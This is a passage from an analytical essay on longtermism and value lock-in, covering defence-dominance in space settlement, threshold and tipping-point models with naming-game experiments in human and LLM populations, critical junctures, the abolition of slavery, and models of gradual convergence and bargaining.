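MacAskill develops the last idea in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*. International relations scholars call a situation "defence-dominant" when territory is much easier to hold than to conquer. On Earth this has never lasted. Castles and trenches favoured defenders until somebody invented a way past them. But if defenders still had the advantage when there was nothing left to invent, they would keep it, and whoever first owned a star system could hold it indefinitely.

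The rule for handing out star systems would then matter enormously. Under "finders keepers", the groups with the most power when settlement began would get nearly everything. An auction would favour whoever was richest at the time. Owners might later trade or give away what they had, but the final distribution would still owe a great deal to the first one. MacAskill thinks the allocation could come soon after a rapid growth in AI capability, because sending small probes to every star system in the Milky Way, and to other galaxies, would probably take only minutes or hours of the Sun's total energy output. (A fixed division like this gives every owner a lasting share, and need not produce a single winner.)

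Defence-dominance would address the problem of shifting influence by holding p constant, but only once the territory has owners. During the race to claim it, speed matters most, and Vinding expects the settlers to be mainly those who most want to expand. The permanent division might therefore preserve the results of a short and very intense competition. The argument also depends on star systems being easy to defend, and nobody knows whether they are.

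Karnofsky sorts the possibilities into three types of future:

- **Full discretionary lock-in.** A government, or a group of powers acting by agreement, can fix whatever features of its society it likes.
- **Predictable competitive dynamics.** Military competition continues, and the most ambitious, productive and aggressive beings come to fill most of the galaxy.
- **True dynamism.** Society stays free and unpredictable, perhaps because people took steps to prevent the other two.

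Only full discretionary lock-in clearly fits the five premises. A future of endless competition is persistent, but who wins a given battle hardly matters if every winner ends up with the same values. In a truly dynamic future, the effects of particular achievements keep fading. Karnofsky responds that the choice among these three types of future might itself be open now and fixed later. If each were equally likely today, establishing any one of them, even the dynamic one, could be the most important event in history. That seems right, as long as the three types differ in expected value. But an altruist would then aim to influence the rules under which societies compete or change, and could leave the choice of ruling values to others.

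### Does civilisation have to settle?

A civilisation could settle into a steady state once the old causes of change are removed, but it might not. In *Thoughts on longtermism*, Baumann (2019) argued that substantial long-term impact depends on reaching such a state, and he considered it plausible but unclear that this would happen. He later pointed out that biological evolution has never reached an equilibrium, which is a reason to doubt that a civilisation would.

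In *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill answers a similar worry by comparing history to a roulette wheel, where the ball moves unpredictably but always ends up in a slot. The analogy proves little alone, because we know that friction slows the ball, and Baumann's question is whether civilisation has anything like friction. MacAskill offers the list of weakening causes as a candidate.

Evolution is much stronger evidence against the idea that competing groups will settle down if left alone than against the idea that a dominant institution could deliberately stop change. Natural selection needs variation, which comes from copying errors, and an institution with good error correction could reduce those almost to zero. No species has ever tried to keep the whole mix of species as it was, let alone had the power to do so. Evolution has also firmly fixed some features, such as the genetic code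 that almost every living thing uses, while leaving others free to change.

Finnveden and colleagues give a more exact form of the argument that a civilisation should eventually fall into a stable state. They assume some fixed chance each year of entering one. With a yearly chance of q, the probability of having done so within n years is

1 − (1 − q)^n

If the chance of lock-in is only one in 100,000 each year, the chance that it happens at some point is 63% over 100,000 years and 99.995% over a million. Karnofsky makes the same point about politics, arguing that a society that opposes lock-in has to keep opposing it, whereas a few years under a government that favours it could be enough to make it permanent.

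Many people would be willing to attempt lock-in. Rulers have often tried to eliminate rival values and have sometimes succeeded. Pope Innocent III's crusade against the Cathars of southern France killed about 200,000 people, and the sect had vanished from Europe by 1350. Better motives can also lead people to seek lock-in. Someone who wants future generations to deliberate freely has a reason to secure the conditions for it, and someone who fears even a single use of a terrible weapon has a reason to want a permanent ban. A very rich society might also need only a small part of its wealth to maintain stability.

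The argument's weak point is its assumption that the chance of lock-in stays fixed. If the chance of entering a stable state is 1% in the first century and then halves every century, the probability that it ever happens is only about 2%. *AGI and Lock-in* replies that several stable states look reasonably possible today, so if they all became permanently very unlikely, that would suggest that something had already stabilised. This is true, but the thing that stabilised could be a firm set of safeguards against lock-in, which is close to Karnofsky's dynamic future.

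States that are very stable but not permanent raise another difficulty. Suppose a civilisation outside a stable state has a one in 100,000 chance of entering one each year, and a one in a million chance of leaving it each year once inside. In the long run, it spends 91% of its time in stable states. But each state lasts only a million years on average, and if the next one is random and independent of the first, an altruist who influenced the first has no influence over the second.

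The argument from a fixed yearly chance of lock-in also doesn't show that altruists have leverage today. If the average wait is 100,000 years, the effects of nearly everything they do now will have faded before lock-in happens. For them to have leverage today, lock-in would have to be fairly near, which is a separate claim.

### Is the outcome still open?

*What We Owe the Future* compares civilisation to molten glass, which a glassblower can shape until it cools and sets. Crooked Timber's *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022) identifies three contentious claims behind the comparison: that society is relatively plastic now, that people can shape its future values, and that history tends to go from early plasticity to later rigidity. The first claim is premise 4, and the second is part of premise 5. Both need separate support, because the mechanisms in *AGI and Lock-in* concern only the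 later rigidity.

Premise 4 could fail through competition. Hanson complains that MacAskill conflates two processes that could each stop values from changing. In one, an immortal power with stable values takes over the world. In the other, long competition in a stable environment makes the "fittest" values the most common. A takeover could fix many different values, depending on who wins, but competition might lead to much the same result from almost any starting point. The outcome would then already be settled, even if it took a very long time to arrive. Karnofsky summarises an earlier Hanson critique describing such a result, in which the population grows until its members have to work nearly all the time just to survive, and beings who do little else fill the world.

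Careful reflection might also lead societies that start with very different values to come to agree, if there are moral truths that any sufficiently thoughtful mind would discover. Finnveden and colleagues mention another route to agreement, evidential cooperation in large worlds. On this theory, beings who reason alike have grounds to act on a shared compromise, even if they live too far apart ever to communicate. Finnveden and colleagues accept that if something like this is true, their claim about preserving many different values would hold only for institutions that refused to pursue certain philosophical questions.

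This is a serious problem for premise 4, because it would leave altruists no reason to prefer one reflecting society over another. How serious it is depends on how many societies would reflect. MacAskill describes several ways in which reflection could stop early. People may one day be able to edit their own beliefs. A religious zealot could choose to be unshakeably certain, and a party loyalist could prove his devotion by making it irreversible. Less extreme people might do the same under social pressure, to show that they would never adopt some hated opinion. Some of these edits would be self-preserving, such as a wish to obey a certain teacher combined with a wish to keep that wish. A dictator might stop reflecting even without such edits, if he never had to hear an opposing argument.

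If such choices are likely, the outcome is open after all, and an altruist could affect it mainly by influencing whether societies keep reflecting. Promoting the right conclusions would be mostly wasted effort, because societies that keep reflecting would reach them anyway. Finnveden and colleagues don't commit themselves to premise 4. They say the future may not be very contingent, partly because almost nobody might want to build an institution whose goals they could never revise.

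### Moving the odds, and what it costs

Even when an outcome is still open, people may not know how to affect it. *A critical analysis of the case for strong longtermism* uses the computer scientist Judea Pearl's theory of causal graphs to raise this concern, and doubts that interventions can affect the far future. Gloor answers that it is enough to predict which institutions will be powerful and stable and will react well to whatever happens, without predicting the next few centuries in detail.

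Greaves and MacAskill also point out that altruists who see no good option today can pay for research into finding one, or invest the money until one appears. To refute premise 5, a critic would therefore have to show that every present option is useless and that no useful one will ever appear. They are right that this is hard to show, but their reply is weaker if lock-in is close, because there is little time for research to succeed or investments to grow.

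Efforts can also push in the wrong direction. MacAskill's book recommends a "long reflection", in which humanity spends perhaps many centuries working out its values before doing anything irreversible, and it suggests limiting how far any one country can outgrow the rest. Hanson objects that a body strong enough to enforce such limits could itself take over and lock in its own values. He guesses that values would converge much faster under central regulation than under open competition. MacAskill acknowledges part of this difficulty as a "lock-in paradox", since preventing a thorough lock-in may require locking in some institutions first. If nobody can tell whether a policy makes a good outcome more or less likely, its expected Δp is close to zero, even if the policy is powerful.

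Even when the direction is clear, the premises do not guarantee high leverage. Asteroid detection is the clearest example because its costs are known. NASA's Spaceguard Survey had cost $71 million by 2012 and had found over 90% of the nearby asteroids at least a kilometre across. On Greaves and MacAskill's restricted estimate of the future population, it saved 0.05 lives per $100, twice as many as bednets do. Finding the remaining asteroids wider than ten kilometres would cost up to $1.2 billion more and save only 0.00003 lives per $100, which is about 800 times worse than bednets. Extinction would be equally bad and permanent in both cases, but saving a life this way would now cost nearly 1,700 times as much, because Spaceguard had already made the cheaper reductions in risk.

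Their estimate for AI involves more guesswork. They start from the 0.1% chance of catastrophe mentioned above and assume that $1 billion of well-chosen spending would remove 1% of it, reducing the risk by one in 100,000. On the restricted estimate, this beats bednets by a factor of 4,000. But if so many people were already working on the problem that another $1 billion reduced the risk by only one in 400 million, the spending would do no better than bednets.

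Greaves and MacAskill call neglectedness "crucial" to their argument for this reason. They aren't sure strong longtermism would still be true if a tenth of the world's income already went to the best long-term projects. As evidence of neglect, they cite a single major foundation that made AI risk a key focus and spent under $30 million a year on it. That was in 2020, so the figure is a poor guide to how crowded the field is now.

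Lock-in may be especially prone to crowding, because the people who would gain from it can see the stakes too. Suppose two sides compete to decide the outcome, and each side's chance of winning equals its share of total spending. If both have spent $1 billion, an extra $1 million raises one side's chance by about 0.025 percentage points. If both have spent $1 trillion, the same $1 million raises it by about 0.000025 percentage points, a thousandth as much, even though the stakes are the same.

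## Thresholds: when a small push decides the outcome

The same effort can shift the odds a lot or hardly at all, depending on crowding and on how evenly balanced the outcome is at the time. A decisive moment requires at least two attractors that civilisation could still reach, a threshold between them, and a present state close to that threshold. Far from any threshold, a small push doesn't change which attractor civilisation reaches, however dramatic the times are.

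### Two attractors and a boundary

A single equation is enough to show this. Let x be the balance between two value systems, so that x = 1 means that one has completely prevailed and x = −1 means that the other has. Suppose x changes at the rate

dx/dt = x − x³

This is one way to fill in the rule f that Baumann left unspecified. The rate is zero when x is −1, 0 or 1, so x can rest at any of these values. If x is slightly above 0, it is larger than x³, so it keeps growing toward 1. If it is slightly below 0, it falls toward −1. So 1 and −1 are attractors, and 0 is the threshold.

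At x = 0.01, the system is moving toward 1. A push of −0.02 takes x to −0.01, and the system ends up at −1 instead. This changes the final state by 2, a hundred times the size of the push.

A small push works only for a short time. Near the threshold, the distance between x and 0 grows about 2.7-fold in each unit of time. After about four units, x is near 0.5, and sending it to −1 takes a push of more than 0.5. A push just over 0.01 would have been enough at the start, so the required push is now about fifty times larger. The original push of −0.02 would now only lower x from 0.50 to 0.48, and x would still rise to 1.

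Anyone who waited for rapid change to identify the decisive moment would be too late. At x = 0.01, x is barely moving. It moves fastest as it passes 0.58, nearly 40 times faster than at 0.01, and by then only a push of more than 0.58 can reverse the outcome.

Because x only ever moves away from the threshold, leverage in this model is highest at the very beginning rather than building to a peak before lock-in. A civilisation can come close to a threshold later in its history only if something outside the equation brings it there, such as a war, an invention or a run of bad luck.

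### Why thresholds don't add leverage on average

Suppose an altruist wants x to end at 1 and treats every value between −1 and 1 as equally likely to be its current position. A push of 0.02 changes the outcome only if x lies between −0.02 and 0, which has a probability of 1%. In that case the final state changes from −1 to 1, a difference of 2. The expected change is therefore 0.02, which equals the size of the push and is the same as the altruist would achieve in the long valley with no ridges.

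Contests for power work in a similar way. In the spending contest described earlier, each side's chance of winning equalled its share of the total. A more general formula gives a side with a share a of the power this probability of winning:

a^k / (a^k + (1 − a)^k)

The number k sets how much a small advantage matters. With k = 1, a side's chance of winning equals its share of the power, a. As k grows, the stronger side wins more reliably, and the contest develops a sharp threshold at 50%. With k = 10, a side that goes from 50% of the power to 51% raises its chance of winning from 50% to almost 60%. A side that goes from 70% to 71% gains only about a hundredth of a percentage point, because it was already almost certain to win.

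The table shows how many percentage points of winning probability a side gains for each extra percentage point of power.

| Share of power | k = 1 | k = 3 | k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 3 | 10 |
| 60% | 1 | 2.2 | 0.7 |
| 70% | 1 | 0.97 | 0.01 |
| 90% | 1 | 0.05 | Almost 0 |
| Average over all shares | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The averages are equal because a side with no power never wins and a side with all of it always does. Going from 0% to 100% of the power in one-point steps therefore adds 100 points to a side's probability of winning, an average of one per step, whatever k is. With k = 10, about 76 of those points come from the ten steps between 45% and 55%. In roughly four-fifths of all positions, an extra point of power is worth less than it would be with k = 1.

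Thresholds therefore concentrate leverage without increasing the total, and the people who benefit are those who know they are near one. With k = 10, an altruist who can identify contests where the share is between 45% and 55%, and helps only in those, gains an average of 7.6 points of probability per point of power. One who can only narrow the share to between 30% and 70% gains 2.5. With k = 1, knowing the share doesn't help, because a point of power has the same effect at every share.

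The constant average assumes that all shares are equally likely. If rivals tend to keep each other in check, close contests will be common, and a high k will increase average leverage. If one side usually dominates, a high k will reduce it. Both models are illustrations, and nobody has measured k for a struggle over the values of a civilisation. But they show that the existence of thresholds in history doesn't establish that altruists have unusual leverage now. We would also need some reason to think that a threshold is near.

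### Tipping points in the laboratory

Social scientists have long suspected that societies have thresholds. *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026) recounts how the sociologist Mark Granovetter formalised the idea in 1978 by assuming that people take up a behaviour once enough of their peers have done so. In a crowd of 100 people, suppose one will start a protest unprompted, another will join once one person has, another once two have, and so on up to 99. Everybody ends up protesting. But if the person who needed one companion needed two instead, the first protester would stand alone and nobody else would join. A survey of people's willingness to protest would hardly detect the difference between the two crowds.

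In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) tested whether real groups have such thresholds. They recruited 194 people online and randomly assigned them to ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, two randomly paired players saw a picture of a face and typed a name for it. They earned money if the names matched and lost money if they didn't. Players saw only their own and their partner's choices, and didn't know the group's size. Every group soon settled on a single name.

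The researchers then brought in confederates who always used the same new name, whatever their partners did. In the five groups where confederates made up 21% or less of the total, an average of 6% of the other players were using the new name at the end. In the other five, where they made up between 25% and 31%, at least 72% of the other players switched to it. One pair of groups differed by a single confederate, and only the group with the extra confederate adopted the new name.

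Centola and colleagues explain this with a model in which people pick whichever name would have served them best in their recent encounters. When there are only a few confederates, players seldom remember enough encounters with the new name to switch. Once there are enough confederates, some players switch, and everyone else then meets the new name more often. When people remember 12 encounters, the critical mass (the smallest committed minority that overturns a convention) is 24.3% of a large population in the model. It rises with memory length but stays well below half even when people remember more than 100 encounters.

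The extra confederate is an example of a small push with a large effect, but the result doesn't scale up directly to whole societies. One person is about 4% of a group of 24, but 4% of a country of 50 million is two million people. A single recruit could still tip a country, but only if the minority were already one person short of the critical mass, and nobody could know that in advance.

Populations of language models also have tipping points, but these vary widely. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) had 24 or 48 copies of a model play a similar game with two letters in place of names. Each copy had a record of its last few rounds. Once a population had settled on one letter, the researchers added copies that always chose the other. The critical mass needed to switch the population ranged from 2%, a single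 copy out of 48, to 67%, depending on the model and the letter.

Populations that started without a convention tended to settle on a particular letter, which was also harder to dislodge than the other. Flint Ashery and colleagues describe this letter as having a larger and deeper basin of attraction. In one model, populations abandoned the weaker letter even without committed agents, so it was not a stable outcome.

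Christopher Barrie and Petter Törnberg suggested that the models might have recognised the game from their training data and reproduced the known result. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) replied, in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, that a model following the textbook strategy would stick with an established convention and not give way to a minority. This is a good answer about tipping, but it doesn't make the models a guide to human behaviour, and the original paper didn't treat them as one.

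Later work with language models suggests that leverage can depend on position as much as on timing. In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) simulated 10,000 agents on a network where a few had far more connections than the rest. The median critical mass was 3% when the committed agents held the best-connected positions, 16% when they were scattered at random, and 35% when they held the least-connected positions.

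Some populations may have no threshold. Dhayalkar (2026), in *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, measured how eight language models changed their confidence in factual claims after hearing from another agent, and used the results to simulate large populations. With four of the eight models, the simulated populations became confident of false claims, whatever the shape of the network. Each exchange moved the average opinion slightly in the same direction, so the starting opinions mainly affected how long the process took. When a system ends up in the same state wherever it starts, the timing of a push makes little difference to the outcome. An altruist would have to change how each exchange moves opinion.

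### From names to moral values

Naming games are good evidence that thresholds can exist when people gain by doing what others do. They are much weaker evidence about moral values, because the players had no reason to care which name won. Centola and colleagues say that 25% is not a universal figure, and that emotional and psychological commitments can make people resist change. When they added a slight bias toward the established name to their model, the critical mass rose only slightly, but a religious conviction is much stronger than that bias.

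People don't always need to match their neighbours' values, either. Drivers have to agree on which side of the road to use, but vegetarians can live among people who eat meat. If the reward for matching is weak, several value systems may coexist, and their shares can change gradually without a tipping point. The laboratory game may therefore be a better model of public norms, such as which opinions people dare to express, than of private beliefs.

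The experiments also had no organised group defending the old name, whereas established values usually have churches, parties or states behind them. Governments can also change norms without first recruiting a quarter of the population. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) cites evidence that legalising a practice can itself change people's attitudes to it.

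Estimates from outside the laboratory vary too much for anyone to know where a threshold lies. Flint Ashery and colleagues mention studies that put the critical mass at 30% to 40% for gender conventions in corporate leadership, and others in which as little as 0.3% of a population set off substantial linguistic and social change. A movement with 5% support could be far above the critical mass or far below it. Under the contest model above, an altruist with such poor information can expect little more than average leverage.

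Easy tipping also makes lock-in harder. If a committed quarter of the population can overturn a convention, another committed quarter can overturn its replacement. The game has two stable outcomes, but neither is locked in as long as new minorities can form. Tipping would lead to lock-in only if the winners could then prevent new minorities from forming, for instance by using AI to detect and suppress dissenters.

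### Critical junctures

Political scientists study decisive moments in real institutions as "critical junctures". They usually describe long stable periods separated by short spells in which much more can change. *The Study of Critical Junctures* (Giovanni Capoccia and Daniel Kelemen, 2007) defines these junctures as relatively short periods with a "substantially heightened probability that agents' choices will affect the outcome of interest". This definition is close to that of a peak in leverage, but it concerns whether choices matter, not how much effort it takes to influence them.

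Capoccia and Kelemen also propose a score for how critical a juncture was:

(P₁ − P₀) / (1 − ln P₁) × ln(T₁ / T₀)

Here P₀ is the lowest probability of the outcome just before or during the juncture, and P₁ is its probability afterwards. T₀ is the length of the juncture, and T₁ is the time from its end until the outcome. If a one-year crisis raises the probability of some outcome from 20% to 90%, and the outcome arrives 50 years later, the score is about 2.5. If the crisis lasts ten years instead, the score is about 1.0. Capoccia and Kelemen mean the score as an aid to thought and don't expect historians to calculate it.

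The score does not include how much effort it would take to change the outcome. A palace coup that no outsider could influence may score as highly as an election that a few thousand volunteers could swing, though only the election would be an opportunity for an altruist.

Capoccia and Kelemen distinguish critical junctures from tipping points. When pressure builds up over a long time, an institution may reach a tipping point and change suddenly, but the probability of change was rising steadily, and no brief period gave people's decisions special weight. They accept that someone acting just before the tipping point might have prevented the change. But if the pressure keeps building, preventing the change once may only delay it. A sudden historical change is therefore poor evidence that a small push could have altered the long-run outcome.

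A critical juncture can also pass without any change. If reformers nearly succeed and the old order then recovers, the outcome was just as open as if they had won. Capoccia has compared interwar European democracies that collapsed with others that survived similar crises, partly because of decisions by their governing elites. Historians who start from big changes and work backwards will miss the cases of survival. Altruists who look to history for examples of leverage may miss them too, since a successful defence of an institution leaves things looking much as they did before.

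Power matters more in these cases than in economic models of lock-in. On Arthur's island, chance settled which side of the road people drove on, but Capoccia and Kelemen point out that in Europe the rule often came from political decisions. Paris made keeping right official in 1794, and Napoleon's conquests then spread the rule to much of the continent. Ordinary drivers had almost no influence over this, even while the question was open. A juncture may greatly increase the leverage of a general or a minister without increasing anyone else's.

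Scholars disagree about how much individual choices matter even at decisive moments, a debate Capoccia reviews in *Critical Junctures*. The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson think a great shock magnifies small existing differences between countries, which then drift apart. On this view, the best time to act may be well before the shock, while those differences are still forming. Others put more weight on decisions made during the juncture. Thomas Ertman attributes Britain's Reform Act of 1832, which changed how the country elected its parliament, partly to the personal choices of two politicians, Robert Peel and the Duke of Wellington. He notes that people had been demanding reform since the mid-eighteenth century without getting it. Other scholars see the Act as the result of a long build-up of pressure. Both accounts fit the timing of the reform, but they differ over what would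 have happened if Peel and Wellington had acted otherwise.

### Did the abolition of slavery depend on a few people?

Longtermists have had the same argument about the abolition of slavery. In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill treats the British campaign against slavery as evidence that activists can change a society's values at the right moment. *Antislavery in What We Owe the Future* (Wyman-McCarthy, 2023) describes how quickly the campaign grew after a small group of activists in London began opposing the slave trade in the late 1780s. Within a few years, people across the country were petitioning parliament and boycotting sugar grown by slaves. Parliament abolished the trade in 1807 and slavery itself in 1833, and the Royal Navy spent decades suppressing other countries' slave trades.

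An older explanation gives activists a much smaller role. In 1944 the historian Eric Williams argued that Britain gave up slavery because its Caribbean colonies were becoming less profitable and free-market ideas were gaining ground. But research in the 1970s showed that the slave economy stayed profitable well into the nineteenth century. An essay in The New York Review of Books reports that the historian Seymour Drescher called the abolition of the British trade "econocide" because it went so strongly against the country's economic interests. This research is good evidence against the view that slavery was dying out because it no longer paid, but it doesn't rule out other causes that could have ended slavery without these particular activists, such as the spread of Enlightenment ideas.

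MacAskill relies heavily on the historian Christopher Leslie Brown. But as Wyman-McCarthy explains, MacAskill stresses that the activists could have chosen differently, while Brown stresses the unusual moment in which they worked. In the interview *Making Sense of Moral Change*, Brown says the American Revolution turned slavery into a political issue because each side found it useful to blame the other for it. Before that, nearly everyone in the empire except the slaves benefited from keeping quiet about it. Brown also doubts that any country would have abolished slavery without Britain's example or pressure, which became a worldwide force only after Napoleon's defeat in 1815.

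If Brown is right, abolition could easily have failed to happen, but no small group could have decided whether it did. No activist could have arranged the American Revolution or made Britain a superpower. Brown says that individuals make a massive difference, and he considers Thomas Clarkson the most important person in England for the movement. But he thinks there might still have been a British antislavery movement if Clarkson had died of smallpox at six. It would have looked different, and Brown says nobody can know how.

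His confidence has also varied. He told the 80,000 Hours podcast that, given where the world stood in the eighteenth century, the changes that followed were "actually very unlikely", though he also said that this can't be proved or disproved. In *Making Sense of Moral Change*, he denies that abolition was inevitable but adds that he is not calling it unlikely or highly contingent.

In its introduction to the episode, 80,000 Hours argues that if abolition had been inevitable, the many civilisations that practised slavery should have produced more than one lasting movement to ban it. The long absence of such movements does suggest that they don't arise easily. But industrial societies are recent, and British power then spread abolition so widely that other countries had little chance to abolish slavery independently. A single case can't show what most industrial societies would eventually have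 done. If they would have abolished slavery a century later, the activists spared millions of people terrible suffering, but their effect on the very long-run future may have been small.

Even if Britain was close to a threshold in the 1780s, it would have been hard to tell. Wyman-McCarthy writes that nobody at the time could have predicted how fast the movement would spread. Most Britons already sensed that slavery was wrong but had done nothing about it. Brown thinks this gap between believing and acting is normal, and he distrusts explanations in which the slave trade became a moral issue once it reached a certain size. As in Granovetter's crowd, private disapproval can be widespread for a long time without visible effect, and an observer can't easily tell whether one more protester would start a movement or stand alone.

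Some of the important work also came long before the supposed moment. Benjamin Lay, a Quaker who had seen slavery in Barbados, was trying to turn his fellow Quakers against it half a century earlier. Most people thought him a crank. Quakers later supplied much of the organisation behind the British campaign, and Clarkson's 1808 history of the movement included a map that showed it as a river system, with Lay as one of the tributaries.

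## Gradual convergence and compromise: when no moment is special

Baumann needs only one coherent case in which a civilisation settles down and no moment matters much more than the others. Three small models illustrate what such a case could look like, each using simple arithmetic for the rule f that he leaves unspecified. Nobody has fitted them to the history of a real civilisation, but they help show what the world would have to be like for him to be right.

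### A pull toward one fixed point

Let x be some feature of society, such as the share of income that people give to strangers, and let m be the level toward which everything else in society pulls it. In each step, x closes a tenth of the gap:

x(t+1) = x(t) + 0.1 × (m − x(t))

If a campaign raises x by 0.1, the increase shrinks to 0.035 after ten steps and to only 0.0005 after fifty. Its total effect over all time equals that of holding x up by 0.1 for ten steps. That may be a great deal of good for the people alive then, but x still ends up at m, and the effect of a later campaign would fade just as fast.

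Raising m by 0.1, however, raises the final level by 0.1, whenever it happens. Similarly, opening a window cools a heated room for a while, but turning the thermostat changes the temperature for as long as the new setting lasts. For a civilisation, the equivalent of the thermostat setting might be the rules under which groups compete.

In this model, no moment is special for anyone pushing x. But the model takes m as given, so it doesn't rule out a special moment for changing m. If a treaty permanently fixed the rules of competition, its signing could be the kind of decisive moment that Baumann thinks may not exist.

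### Averaging toward a consensus

In a model named after the statistician Morris DeGroot, people repeatedly move their views toward a weighted average of everyone's. Suppose three groups hold positions of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.9 on some question, and their views carry weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The weighted mean is

0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.46

In each step, every group moves a tenth of the way toward this mean. After one step they are at 0.226, 0.586 and 0.856. The weighted mean is still 0.46, because the weighted moves up and down cancel out. After 45 steps the groups are less than 0.01 apart, and they all converge on 0.46.

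Now suppose someone persuades the second group to move up by 0.1. This raises the weighted mean, and therefore the final consensus, by 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03, from 0.46 to 0.49. The push has the same effect on the final consensus at step 1 as at step 100. By step 100 the groups have practically agreed, so the push opens a small new gap between them, and they then converge on 0.49.

Lock-in is easy to add to this model. Suppose random events move the weighted mean up or down by 0.01 in each step, and after step 100 the groups write the result into a permanent constitution. The standard deviation of the final result (roughly, how far off a good forecast will typically be) is 0.10 at the start, 0.07 halfway through, and 0.01 with one step to go. The uncertainty shrinks gradually, but persuading the second group is worth exactly 0.03 at every step until the constitution is written, after which nobody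 can change anything. The kind of case Baumann described is therefore coherent.

This result depends on a kind of drift in which random events add to the effect of a push without erasing any of it. In the earlier example, where drift erased a tenth of an altruist's achievement every decade, leverage rose as lock-in approached. Real history surely contains both kinds of drift. A new government may keep its predecessor's reforms and add some of its own, or it may repeal them.

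In the averaging model, the effect of persuasion depends on which group one persuades, but not on when. Persuading the first group to move by 0.1 shifts the consensus by 0.05, while the same move by the third group shifts it by only 0.02. Timing does matter when changing the weights. Transferring 0.1 of the weight from the first group to the third at the start raises the consensus from 0.46 to 0.53. After 20 steps, the same transfer raises it by less than 0.01, because the two groups nearly agree by then.

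### Early effort without a threshold

The third model is an urn, named after the mathematician George Pólya. It starts with one red ball and one blue ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back along with another of the same colour, and repeats. The colours could stand for two value systems that win converts in proportion to the followers they already have. The share of red balls eventually settles at a value that can be anywhere between 0 and 1.

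At every stage, the expected final share of red equals its current share. Adding one red ball at the start raises that share from 1/2 to 2/3, a gain of about 0.17. Once there are 50 balls of each colour, an extra red ball raises it from 50/100 to 51/101, a gain of about 0.005.

| Balls in the urn, evenly split | Gain in expected final share from one extra ball | Where the final share would end up 95% of the time without it |
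|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.17 | 0.03 to 0.97 |
| 10 | 0.045 | 0.21 to 0.79 |
| 100 | 0.005 | 0.40 to 0.60 |
| 1,000 | 0.0005 | 0.47 to 0.53 |

The outcome becomes locked in gradually as the urn fills, with no threshold. In Arthur's market a lead of 21 adoptions decided the outcome, whereas here each extra ball only makes a slightly larger final share more likely. Leverage is highest at the beginning, so an altruist who saved all their effort until the outcome was nearly locked in would achieve almost nothing.

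This assumes that adding a ball always takes the same effort. Adding 1% more balls raises the expected share by 0.005, whether that means adding one ball to 100 or ten to 1,000. If the effort needed to gain influence grows in proportion to the size of society, as seems likely when a village grows into a nation, leverage per unit of effort stays level. Early altruists may also not know that their urn will matter.

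### Bargains and the division of space

People with different values may also settle their differences by bargaining, without anyone changing their mind. In the simplest case, two parties divide some resources and each wants as much as possible. A standard solution, named after the mathematician John Nash, chooses the division that maximises the product of their gains, after raising each gain to the power of that party's bargaining strength. If the first party has strength a and gets a share x, the solution maximises

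x^a × (1 − x)^(1 − a)

The maximum is at x = a. A party with 30% of the bargaining power gets 30% of the resources, and one more point of power brings one more point of resources, whether the party starts at 10% or 90%. Under the contest formula with k = 10, a point of power was worth ten times as much in an even contest and almost nothing in a lopsided one.

The division of space could work like such a bargain. *AGI and Lock-in* includes an example of lock-in in which many independent groups send out waves of colonists in different directions and nobody can ever coordinate them again. If star systems are also easy to defend, each group keeps what it first claims. If groups divide the Milky Way's roughly 100 billion stars in proportion to their power, a group that raises its share from 1% to 1.001% permanently gains about a million stars. The lock-in is complete, but the group's influence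 on the outcome is only proportional to its power.

In Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk*, MacAskill and Assadi argue against a view they call "Dichotomy", roughly that the future will be either close to the best possible or nearly worthless by comparison. Part of their argument is that if groups with different values each end up with part of the cosmos, the total value can fall anywhere in between.

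### Will values converge?

MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse examine both routes, agreement and bargaining, in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025). They assume that only a narrow range of futures would be close to the best possible. Reaching that range by agreement would require most people with power to understand what makes a future good and care enough to act on it, which they think is unlikely.

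People already agree on the value of health, wealth and freedom, but these are useful for almost any goal. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the agreement to break down once technology lets people pursue their final goals more precisely. A life designed for the greatest possible pleasure might turn into uniform bliss with hardly any desires left, and someone who thinks a good life consists of satisfying desires would consider that a poor one. Some present agreement also comes from outside pressure. The Mormon Church endorsed polygamy until the US government pressed it to stop, and in 1890 its president announced a revelation against the practice. Most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy.

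More reflection might drive people further apart. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest modelling reflection as a random walk, in which the expected distance between two people who start with the same views grows with the square root of time. A hundred times as much reflection would then leave them ten times as far apart. In DeGroot's model, views converge because everyone keeps listening to everyone else. Which model fits better may depend on whether people reflect together or each with their own AI adviser.

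Moral truths, if there are any, could bring people's moral views back together. But MacAskill and Moorhouse think these truths would probably strike most people as very strange, and that people might refuse to act on them or even to learn them. If there are no such truths, they see little reason for different people to arrive at exactly the same views. Even two people who want to create as much happiness as possible would still have to agree on which kinds of minds and experiences produce it most efficiently.

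This is a strong argument against expecting exact agreement, but a civilisation could reach a stable outcome with much less agreement, and Baumann's gradual case needs only stability. People can accept the same institutions for centuries without agreeing on the best use of a galaxy.

Survey evidence gives little support to the idea that values are converging by themselves. In *Worldwide divergence of values*, Jackson and Medvedev (2024) analysed the World Values Survey's interviews with 406,185 people in 76 national cultures between 1981 and 2022. For each of 40 questions, they scaled the national averages from 0 to 1 and measured their spread. The spread grew for 27 of the questions, including by 141% on whether homosexuality is justifiable and by 61% on euthanasia. Between each country's first and latest surveys, the share of people who named obedience as an important quality in a child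 fell from 39% to 18% in Australia and rose from 32% to 49% in Pakistan.

Growing richer did not make countries' values converge either. Between 2000 and 2020, average income in both Canada and Hong Kong rose from about $25,000 to about $50,000. Acceptance of homosexuality rose in both places, but the gap between them widened by half.

Jackson and Medvedev did find convergence within regions. Geographical closeness was weakly related to similar values in the first wave of the survey, with a standardised effect of 0.16, which rose to 0.35 by the seventh. DeGroot's model can produce the same pattern if each group gives weight only to neighbours in its own region. Each region then approaches its own consensus rather than a global one.

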